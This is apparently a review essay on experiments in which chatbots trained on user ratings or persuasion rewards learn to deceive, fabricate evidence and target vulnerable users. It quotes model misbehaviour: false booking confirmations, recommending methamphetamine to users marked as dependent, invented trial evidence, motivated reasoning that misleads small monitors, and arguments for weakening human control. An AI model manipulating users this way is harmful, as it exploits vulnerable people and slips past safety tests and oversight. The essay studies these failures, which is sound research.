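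The same training also made problematic behavior much more common in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues tuned the training less carefully for these models and expect better tuning would have produced larger increases. The effect is therefore not limited to one model, although all four models tested are small by current standards.

### How much the setup guaranteed

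An obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the feedback to be exploitable. According to the instructions for rating replies, the user in the overspending scenario wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and the user in the booking setting doesn't like errors. Manipulative replies therefore earned higher ratings by design.

The safety-trained chatbot found those replies through random sampling within a few rounds, which the design did not guarantee. This is the most informative result in these settings, and it suggests that safety training of this kind gives little protection once ratings consistently favor the opposite behavior.

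Williams and colleagues give several reasons why some real people might rate replies this way. Some users like having their opinions confirmed. Many rate a reply before they feel the consequences, or cannot see what the chatbot did. A few may deliberately reward harmful answers. The argument is strongest for bookings, where even a sensible user would be happy with a convincing false confirmation. It is weaker for therapy, because many people who want to quit gambling would presumably dislike a therapist who encouraged them to continue.

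The advice setting is the hardest to defend, and Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. In their simulation, harmful actions consistently lead to a good experience, but a real patient who skips transplant medication may become seriously ill. They suggest that a real chatbot could instead learn which users are likely to enjoy a risky choice in the short term and encourage only those users. That would depend on how predictable such experiences are and what the chatbot knows about the user. The result also depends on GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how users would respond to the advice. The chatbot learned to change these estimates, but real patients might be harder to sway.

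### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Williams and colleagues then dropped the assumption that every therapy user was gameable. They gave the chatbot notes on each user, similar to those stored by the memory feature in commercial products. For gameable users, the notes included traits such as relying too much on the chatbot or being easy to convince. The other users came across as independent and gave high ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behavior.

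Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to those users and appropriate replies to nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues illustrated this with a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife. They wrote two versions of him, one independent and one gullible, that were otherwise identical. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

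A simple calculation shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose a manipulative reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, while an honest reply always earns 0. With 2% gameable users, the average rewards are:

- manipulating everyone: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96
- honesty with everyone: 0
- manipulating only gameable users: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02

Targeting scores only slightly higher on average, but a full point higher in conversations with gameable users. Training can reinforce targeting in any of these conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that their number probably matters more than their share. If a product collected a million rated conversations, 2% would be 20,000 examples.

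The calculation assumes that the chatbot recognizes gameable users perfectly. If it manipulates a fraction h of gameable users and a fraction f of the others, its average reward is 0.02h − 0.98f, which is positive only if h is more than 49 times f. A rare vulnerability is therefore worth targeting only when the chatbot has very good evidence of who has it. The notes in the experiment provided such evidence, since they nearly stated who was gameable.

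### When the notes do not say who is gullible

Williams and colleagues worried about this too, because "gullible" means almost the same as "gameable". They ran four more versions of the therapy experiment in which half the users were gameable.

In one version, the users differed only in an arbitrary preference: gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The notes might mention a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" in the original notes had made the model more careful.

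Two versions removed the notes, leaving the chatbot only the opening message to go by. When that message gave clear hints, the chatbot again learned quickly. When the hints were subtle, it struggled to tell the users apart after one message but could do so after a second.

In the last version, both groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot had to identify gameable users from how they continued the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. With the rewards assumed above and half the users gameable, the average reward for this behavior would be 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.20, or about +0.28. If only 2% were gameable, it would be about −0.18, which is worse than the reward for honesty. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the error rates to change with the share of gameable users. Their evidence for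 targeting a 2% minority therefore applies to cases where the chatbot has informative notes. The other four versions show that it can learn from weaker signals when gameable users are common.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have exaggerated the contrast between the two groups. On milder topics such as overeating and overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible, so identical replies could be scored differently. This cannot explain the plain difference between the replies to the two Mateos, but it makes the exact rates less certain.

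Paid annotators give a model less opportunity for this kind of targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not the weaknesses of one annotator. A chatbot with a long memory has much more information about its user.

### When users' wishes are hidden

Targeting requires some sign of what each user wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied training where almost no such sign is available. They used RLVER, a published method that trains empathetic chatbots by using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In its standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50% when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters.

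They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In half of the posts, readers had blamed the poster. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and did not mention anything they had done wrong.

The original model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault. Training without validation-seekers left the rate at 34 to 36%, and the rate rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training. The model also endorsed blameless posters more often and distinguished them from posters at fault about as well as before, so it had become more willing to side with posters in general.

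Asking the chatbot for honesty hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to some posts asking it to say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it.

When the chatbot could see each user's goal during training, it mostly tailored its endorsements to those goals instead, as in the study by Williams and colleagues. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to endorse at-fault posters who had other goals.

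The earlier calculation extends to the hidden case. Let s be the share of users who reward validation with +1, and let c be the amount that everyone else deducts for it. Validating everyone then earns more reward than honesty if s − (1 − s)c is positive, which at a share of 24.6% requires c to be below about 0.33. The other users in this simulation may not have objected strongly. Zhang and colleagues note that the chatbot rarely tried challenging a user during training, so the reward had few chances to reinforce that behavior. If their trend continues down to small shares, a hidden minority of 2% would raise endorsement by less than one percentage point. A small vulnerable group would therefore have little effect on how the chatbot treats everyone if its members stayed hidden, but a chatbot that could recognize them might harm most of them.

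Zhang and colleagues also marked the user's type with a meaningless tag. Unlike the favorite colors, the tag did not lead to targeting. But they ran this test only once, and the run differed from the others in more than the tag, so it is unclear how easily a chatbot learns to use arbitrary cues.

Endorsement also rose when the reward came from another model that rated whole conversations without seeing the user's goal, so the rise was not specific to the emotion score. With this reward, a 50% share of validation-seekers raised endorsement by 13 points for posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, compared with 17 points under the original reward. The rating model could see how users reacted, so its ratings may have reflected their preferences indirectly.

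Zhang and colleagues also compared six publicly released empathetic models with the models they were built from. Five of the six more often endorsed posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The developers had also changed the data, rewards and algorithms, so the user mix is only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues had registered predictions in advance for two of the models, and only one of those two clearly showed the effect.

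### Why standard tests missed the change

A company that trained a chatbot on user approval might hope that its usual safety tests would detect manipulation. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much the chatbot's feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on whether the user likes the work or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes each sentence 25 times, and the score is the probability that at least one completion is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

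| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests detected some change in the political chatbot and in the therapy chatbot whose users were all gameable. The therapy chatbot with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original, and the booking chatbot scored exactly as it had before it learned to lie. The advice chatbot appeared safer on every test, although it now steered more users toward risky actions.

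The chatbots' harmful behavior carried over from training to new topics, and sometimes to entirely different tasks. The advice chatbot, for instance, consistently lied about failed bookings, which it had never handled in training. The tests seem to have missed the change because they don't cover failed tools or risky decisions.

For the targeted chatbot, the tests also lack the cue that triggers the behavior. A chatbot trained to target gameable users advised strongly against trying methamphetamine when it had no notes about the user who asked. It recommended the drug after Williams and colleagues added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, although here the trigger came from the users' ratings.

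Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their Qwen chatbots scored within about 0.04 of the original model on standard sycophancy tests, but their rate of endorsing posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 percentage points. One common measure of validation was uninformative because it also counted warm replies that told posters they were at fault. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models separately on people who are in the wrong, including some who ask for honesty.

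Developers can look for such problems more directly by having LLM judges read conversations from the training setting, which outside testers usually can't access. Williams and colleagues found that this worked fairly well for blatant cases in therapy and politics, but the judges often missed subtle steering. The researchers also tried adding safety data and filtering out harmful examples, with mixed results.

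### Reasoning that justified the harm

To learn how a trained chatbot would explain its replies, Williams and colleagues also asked one to write its reasoning in a scratchpad that the user could not see. The chatbot had been trained with therapy users, 10% of whom were gameable, and had not used a scratchpad during training.

For gameable users, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice in its scratchpad as good for the user. In one example, a man called Pedro has been off methamphetamine for three days and is struggling to stay awake at work. The chatbot reasoned that a small dose would help him keep his job and feel hopeful, and planned to leave out the drug's dangers. For a version of Pedro with more independent traits, it planned to warn him about relapse and suggest other ways to cope.

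To make such justifications as difficult as possible, Williams and colleagues told the chatbot that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die painfully if he took the drug. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 samples. In one scratchpad it wrote that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the warning as saying that he would die without the drug. Very occasionally, it openly stated a harmful goal in a scratchpad, such as keeping control over the user's life.

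Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to do. The reasoning does not establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Simpler instructions had produced vague claims about helping the user, so the researchers told the chatbot to state its goals, explain them and then justify those explanations. This may have led it to give reasons that played no part in its reply. Using a scratchpad could also change the chatbot's behavior. In the booking setting, the trained chatbot stopped inventing information when it had a scratchpad, though it still didn't mention the error.

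Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this more systematically. They trained Llama 3 8B with a similar method but let it reason throughout, and they based the reward on fixed preferences rather than user approval. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Four others learned to prefer the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff and the delayed payoff, respectively. Howe and Carroll then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite behavior.

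As training went on, all five models broke the principles more often and wrote more strained arguments that they were following them. One justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people into acting against racism. The same thing happened whether training favored caution or risk, so the effect is not limited to harmful behavior. The setup may explain some of the effect, because in four of the settings the model was instructed to give its preferred answer before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly.

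Such reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. Howe and Carroll used the untrained Llama model to check whether answers followed the principles. As training progressed, the monitor increasingly approved violations when it saw the reasoning that it had caught when it saw only the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 examples. Companies often use small models as monitors because they are fast and cheap, so the weakness could matter in practice, but it depends on both the monitor and the model being monitored.

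### Would real users have the same effect?

No real users rated the chatbots in any of these experiments. In three of the four settings that Williams and colleagues studied, the raters were copies of the Llama model being trained. The chatbot may have learned to give responses that Llama rates highly but people would not like.

*PRISM-X* (2026) compares models' conversations with simulated and human users. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while the human users were less so. In conversations with humans, sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other, whereas models became less sycophantic after simulated users became more so. Simulated users may therefore be easier to please at first, but short simulations could also miss flattery that builds up between models and real people.

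Simulations can also be sensitive to small changes in instructions. In a test described in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), researchers told simulated users to use fewer polite phrases. After this change, 11 of 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty category, although the overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%. The ratings in the booking setting depended on a few short instructions, including the one about disliking errors, and a slightly more forgiving simulated user might have given the chatbot less incentive to lie.

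Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small group of real people who resemble their gameable users. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human evaluators. Because the models had no prior information about those evaluators, Williams and colleagues expect real users to be easier to exploit. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish how common the effect is. A person who wants to gamble may still give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encourages it, and these studies didn't measure how often that happens.

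The experiments also provide little evidence about manipulation that builds up over time, such as a chatbot spending weeks making someone dependent on it before that earns any reward. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns but saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. Training over more turns was unstable, and they conclude that their method was too weak to learn from distant rewards. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

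## Training for persuasion against simulated audiences

Unlike a chatbot trained for approval, a model trained to persuade has to convince someone who starts out doubtful, and it may run out of honest arguments before it succeeds. Several teams have trained models to persuade simulated jurors, shoppers, voters and debaters. They disagree about how much manipulation results, partly because they measured different things.

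### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

Wei and colleagues built their main experiment from records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases includes a description of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, such as a constable's testimony about where he found some stolen clothes. One model plays the prosecutor and receives the list. Another plays the juror and receives only the charge and the prosecutor's arguments. The prosecutor makes three arguments of about 500 words each, and after each one the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the shift in the juror's belief over the whole game, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

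The fixed list makes fabrication countable, because an LLM judge can compare the prosecutor's claims in the courtroom game with it. In an open debate about school uniforms, someone would have to find out whether each study a model cites exists. The judge counts only specific, checkable additions: a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It does not count unjustified conclusions such as "he must have known", and it labels distortions of real items separately as misrepresentation. It also leaves out doubtful cases, so the count probably understates how much the prosecutor made up.

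In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Both were fabricated. Neither is on the list, and the records end in 1913, before video surveillance existed. The prosecutor also misrepresented the evidence by claiming that the bag was in a room only one defendant could enter, although according to the list the key was on the outside of the door.

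### How training changed the arguments

Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. Against a stubborn juror, who started out 10% sure of guilt, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Both trained prosecutors thus left the juror 96% sure of guilt on average. The prosecutor's instructions described wrongful convictions as harmful, but the reward did not penalize them.

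Over 100 training updates, the models went from fabricating about one claim per game against this juror to fabricating more than six. They also used over 25% more distinct misaligned strategies per game, and fabrication, misrepresentation and belief coercion (telling the juror what to believe) increased the most. A model with 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

Fabrication was less common against a neutral juror, who starts at 50%. After training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of these games, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror's belief has more room to rise, by up to 90 percentage points instead of 50. It was also instructed to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence" and to discount rhetoric. A prosecutor whose real evidence is all circumstantial can meet that standard only by inventing something, such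 as a video. Because the jurors differed in both starting belief and instructions, the comparison does not show which difference mattered more.

The design also made lying unusually safe. Both jurors were told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true. A juror who followed these instructions had no reason to question the video, and there was no defense lawyer to object. As with the booking chatbot, the listener could not see the record that would have exposed the lie. The experiment therefore shows what a persuasion reward can do when fabrication works and goes unpunished, but it provides little evidence of how often real listeners are in the jurors' position.

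The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented. Training overrode that instruction, much as training on ratings overrode the safety training of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied.

After their courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in tasks they had never trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller who knows the truth about features such as a garage or a quiet street tries to get a buyer to view a house. In another, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The nutrition test is narrow, though, since its 28 versions all draw on the same five facts.

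The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as both juror and judge. The judge's labels did not affect the reward in this experiment, so training did not directly reward the prosecutor for fooling the judge. But arguments that exploit the juror's weaknesses might also fool the judge, even though the judge has the evidence list. When Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutors on a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the differences between training methods were similar, which suggests that the results are not specific to one juror.

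They also asked doctoral students to review the judge's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of them. The students saw the judge's verdicts instead of labeling the games from scratch, which may have raised agreement. The check also did not cover the models whose fabrications had multiplied, because the games came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. Moderate labeling errors could not explain a rise from one to six, but the exact counts are less certain.

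### Lying or failing to recognize a falsehood

When Wei and colleagues later questioned their models about claims the models had fabricated, the models labeled some false and others true. To find out how training affected these answers, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims each from the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the models from all three points whether each claim was true.

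The model was asked about the claim in two ways. In the direct version, it saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, the trial was replayed up to the moment before the fabrication, and the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. A claim looks like a lie if the model made it in court but rejects it when asked. If the model accepts the claim, it looks more like a hallucination, meaning a falsehood that the model does not recognize as one.

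Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognize, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But when the models were tested on the same claims, later ones recognized fewer fabrications, so training also seems to have weakened the model's ability to tell fabrications from the evidence. All the models made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues take the mid-trial errors as a sign that pressure increases hallucination. But a model trained to win convictions might stick to a false claim when the judge asks about it, so the wrong answers could be lies rather than hallucinations. This objection applies less to the direct question, though even there a correct answer does not establish that the model recognized the falsehood while writing it.

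Some of the claims are also less clear-cut than the surveillance video. One comes from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. If the list doesn't mention this, calling the claim true is a smaller mistake than accepting an invented document.

### Sound arguments also earned reward

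Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which strategies the reward favored. The prosecutors' instructions varied, and some allowed only one named strategy. The judge recorded which of the 42 catalogued strategies each prosecutor used, and the researchers measured how strongly each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief.

The researchers correlated the use of each strategy with the final belief after removing from both the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and instructions. This shows whether, for a given case and setup, games with the strategy ended in more belief than games without it. A simple correlation would be misleading because if prosecutors appeal to logic mainly when the evidence is strong, logic will look persuasive just because those cases are easy to win.

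The reward did not depend on the tactics used. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the strongest positive correlations with success. Logical appeal and anchoring (setting a reference point for later judgments), which Wei and colleagues class as legitimate, also correlated with success.

The fabrications may have multiplied because, as Wei and colleagues suggest, training favors whichever successful behavior is easiest to discover. The theory of Shapira and colleagues offers a complementary explanation, which is that a trait nearly every reply already has cannot become much more common. If most arguments already appealed to logic, training could not make such appeals much more common, but a prosecutor can always invent another witness.

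The correlations don't establish that each strategy worked by itself. Belief coercion may often appear alongside dramatic new evidence, which could explain its apparent success. A language model told that guilt is now over 90% likely may also simply repeat the number, which a human juror would be less likely to do. Openly urging someone to update a belief is at most a borderline case of manipulation, so the growth in fabrication is much clearer evidence of a shift toward manipulation.

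### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied tasks closer to what companies and campaigns might pay for. Their models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each source, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the audience from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

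El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the audience thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked about 1,000 new messages per task for problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in parentheses.

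| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

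The best-known result is the 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to about 48. Most of the other changes are much smaller. The 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches in 1,000. Repeated checks of its pitches gave rates from 0.68% to 0.98% before training and from 0.98% to 1.46% afterward, so much of the apparent increase could be noise in the labels.

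Across both methods, the rate of problems rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training, even though the audience liked them better. Before training, Llama's posts contained nearly five times as much disinformation as Qwen's. Perhaps the invented details did not appeal to this audience, in which case the theory predicts that selection would remove them.

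The labels are also broader or narrower than their names suggest. A message counts as disinformation if it contains a number that is not in the source, even if the number is correct. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. The populism label covers phrases like "fight for the people." El and Zou treat such phrases as a sign of misalignment because, they argue, this rhetoric oversimplifies issues and divides people. But a candidate can promise to fight for the people without deceiving or exploiting anyone.

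Human annotators mostly agreed with the labels in a check of 100 messages, though less often for unsafe encouragement. The check covered only 20 messages per label, too few to measure error rates of one or two percent, and most of the increases are no larger than that.

### Did the audience reward the problems?

If persuasion training causes misrepresentation by rewarding it, misrepresentation should increase when sales do. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, but the trained model's pitches beat the original model's only 50.08% of the time. An advantage this small gives little reason to think that the audience selected for misleading pitches. The increase may be noise, or a side effect of training a model on its own writing. Comparing the trained model with one trained on randomly chosen pitches would help separate these explanations.

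The paper's abstract makes the link between persuasive success and harmful behavior look stronger than it is, because some of the results it puts together come from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. The Llama model that produced the sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, the abstract combines a gain in votes from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The social media figures all come from the same model.

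Even there, selection cannot account for the whole increase. If 1.66% of posts contain an unsupported number, then at most about 3.3% of pairs contain such a post. If the audience always preferred that post and the model copied the winners perfectly, the rate would rise to about 3.3%. Qwen reached 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. It may have learned a broader habit from the winning posts, such as adding vivid detail, and so produced more invented numbers than those posts contained.

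El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Persuasion improved about as much as before, and considerably more in sales, but problems rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation increased with both methods and both models. Unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average, and election disinformation barely changed. The effect on honesty therefore depends on the simulated audience, even when the rewarded outcome stays the same.

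The gains in persuasion carried over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% it got with simulated shoppers. Each person judged many pairs, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent answers. Participants also only stated a preference and didn't buy anything.

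GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, which would be only one or two of the 49, so most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as clearer or more appealing writing. This test therefore does not show that people preferred deceptive pitches. A company could see real sales improve after this kind of training without noticing a small increase in misleading claims that the improvement did not depend on.

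### Persuaders that added information

Cheng and You (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They started from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a persuader who does not lie decides in advance what information the listener will receive. The listener knows this policy and updates their beliefs rationally.

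Suppose 10% of defendants are guilty and a juror convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no evidence, the juror acquits everyone. The prosecutor then adopts a test that flags every guilty defendant and one in nine innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 10 who are guilty and 10 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, so the juror convicts. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 20% even though the juror understands how the test works.

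But the juror's average belief is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. In this theory, a persuader can rearrange a rational listener's beliefs but cannot raise their average. In the Old Bailey game, the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.1 to 0.96 on average. Unless 0.1 greatly understated the share of defendants who were guilty, a rational juror would have noticed that this prosecutor produces decisive proof in every case and learned to discount that proof.

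Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for claims taken mostly from online debates, such as that governments should not ban smartphones for children under 16. The listener, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7, and the reward was the gain in this rating. Training raised the average gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. When the listener was a Mistral model not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, so the trained model had not just learned what persuades one listener.

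Cheng and You conclude that the trained models learned to give more information and to be better calibrated, in line with the theory. They support this with side-by-side examples. In one, about the claim that ice melts when heated, the untrained model spoke vaguely about thermodynamics, and the listener remained neutral. The trained versions gave the melting point and explained what happens to the molecules, and the listener began to agree.

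The trained models gave more information, but it was not always better. One version falsely claimed that ice's melting point gradually increases as heating continues. In the smartphone debate, another cited two studies by author and year, while the untrained model had cited none. Cheng and You did not check whether the studies exist or support the argument, or measure truthfulness in general.

They also classified the strategies that various models used and found mostly evidence, credibility and appeals to the importance of an issue. But none of their eight categories is for deception, so a made-up statistic would count as evidence. Their results show that training can make arguments more detailed and more convincing to a model. This could reflect more honest persuasion, more fabrication or both.

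### Why the results differ

All three experiments are consistent with models learning that specific, authoritative-sounding detail persuades simulated listeners. The studies may differ more in what they call this behavior than in what the models learned. In the Old Bailey game, a prosecutor who adds a precise new detail is fabricating by definition, while in an open debate the same habit can look like informing the listener. Qwen's extra numbers in social media posts also fit this pattern.

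Simulated listeners may be especially susceptible to signs of credibility. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of single persuasive messages with records of whether people changed their minds. Every model tested agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Training against them could therefore over-reward impressive citations and under-reward playing on someone's feelings. Training against real listeners would probably produce a different mix of manipulative tactics, though it is hard to predict whether it would produce more manipulation overall.

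The persuaders also differed in how much true material they had. A model arguing about smartphones can draw on everything it learned about them in its original training. The prosecutor could honestly use only the items on its list. After presenting those, it could become more convincing only by reasoning better, using stronger rhetoric or making things up. Real persuaders can also have many true points to make or only a few, depending on, say, the quality of the product they are selling.

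The gains in persuasion also differed greatly. Wei and colleagues' smaller model gained 37 percentage points of belief. Cheng and You's model gained 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 3% of the range, with the listener it was trained against. Even if both rewards favored fabrication equally, a model that changed so little would probably fabricate less.

The listeners' instructions seem a less convincing explanation. Cheng and You told their listener that it was "not naive or easily manipulated," which sounds like the opposite of telling a juror to accept all evidence as true. But they also told it that the persuader used information objectively, and neither listener could look anything up.

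Researchers could test these explanations by checking the citations in Cheng and You's debates before and after training. They could also show Wei and colleagues' juror the evidence list before it gives its final answer, to see whether fabrication still grows when it is easy to catch. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might reduce the problem, because people have outside knowledge and may punish invented claims.

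Cheng and You asked 45 participants to review 149 debates in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade the simulated Llama listener. Depending on the round, participants considered the direction in which the listener's opinion changed reasonable in 77 to 85% of cases. But they were judging whether the listener's response made sense, which is easier than predicting whether they would have changed their own minds.

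### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, someone instructed the model to persuade. A developer might also worry that a model trained to sell shoes would start pushing opinions on users who only wanted to talk. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this concern by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims from an Anthropic dataset, after removing 280 that were deliberately deceptive. The model learned by imitating the arguments and received no reward for changing anyone's mind.

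In the test, a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and the instructions did not mention persuasion. An LLM judge then decided whether the model's reply tried to talk the user into the claim. The share of replies that did rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 59% to 72% for harmless opinions, and from 25% to 33% for claims in favor of weakening human control over AI. For plainly harmful claims, it rose from 0% to 4%. In one of these cases, a user said kidnapping and torture were wrong, and the trained model called this view "deeply troubling" and argued that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

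The training format may explain part of the effect. Each example presented a claim and then an argument for it, so the model may have learned to argue for whatever claim comes up. But Chang and colleagues report that the trained model also often took a firm position against a claim, where the original model would have presented both sides. They counted only arguments in favor, so their measure excludes replies that try to talk a user out of a conspiracy theory.

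The researchers also tried to produce the behavior without training, by adding a pattern associated with a trait such as sycophancy or persuasion to the model's internal activity while it wrote. This had little consistent effect. Training on openly malicious replies had a far larger effect, raising the rate for harmful claims from 0 to 82%. The 4% from harmless persuasion data is small by comparison, but it would still be a serious problem in a product with many users.

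The study measures attempts, so it does not show whether anyone would have believed the model or whether it used manipulative means. It covers one small model and one persuasion dataset, and people did not check the judge's labels. It suggests that removing false arguments from the training data is not enough to confine persuasion to the topics a developer had in mind. It is not clear whether training with a reward for successful persuasion would also make models persuade outside the intended topics. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors kept fabricating in new settings, but only in ones where their task was still to persuade.

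The simulated audience may also contribute to the problem. In August 2026, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues published *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. As the title indicates, models trained to persuade revealed how readily other language models give up true beliefs. Training against such an audience rewards bad arguments for true and false claims alike, so it does little to teach the persuader which claims are true.

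## Training on the judgments of real people

A model that learns to persuade a simulated audience may learn arguments that real people would reject. Real people get bored or suspicious, and some check what they read. If they rate a lie highly, they do so without a researcher telling them to. Collecting their judgments is slow and expensive, so researchers usually do it once, train a reward model on those judgments, and then recruit new people to measure the result.

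### What preference data reward

Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analyzed a public Anthropic dataset in which people picked the more helpful of two replies. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful and whether it matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature predicted people's choices when the others were equal.

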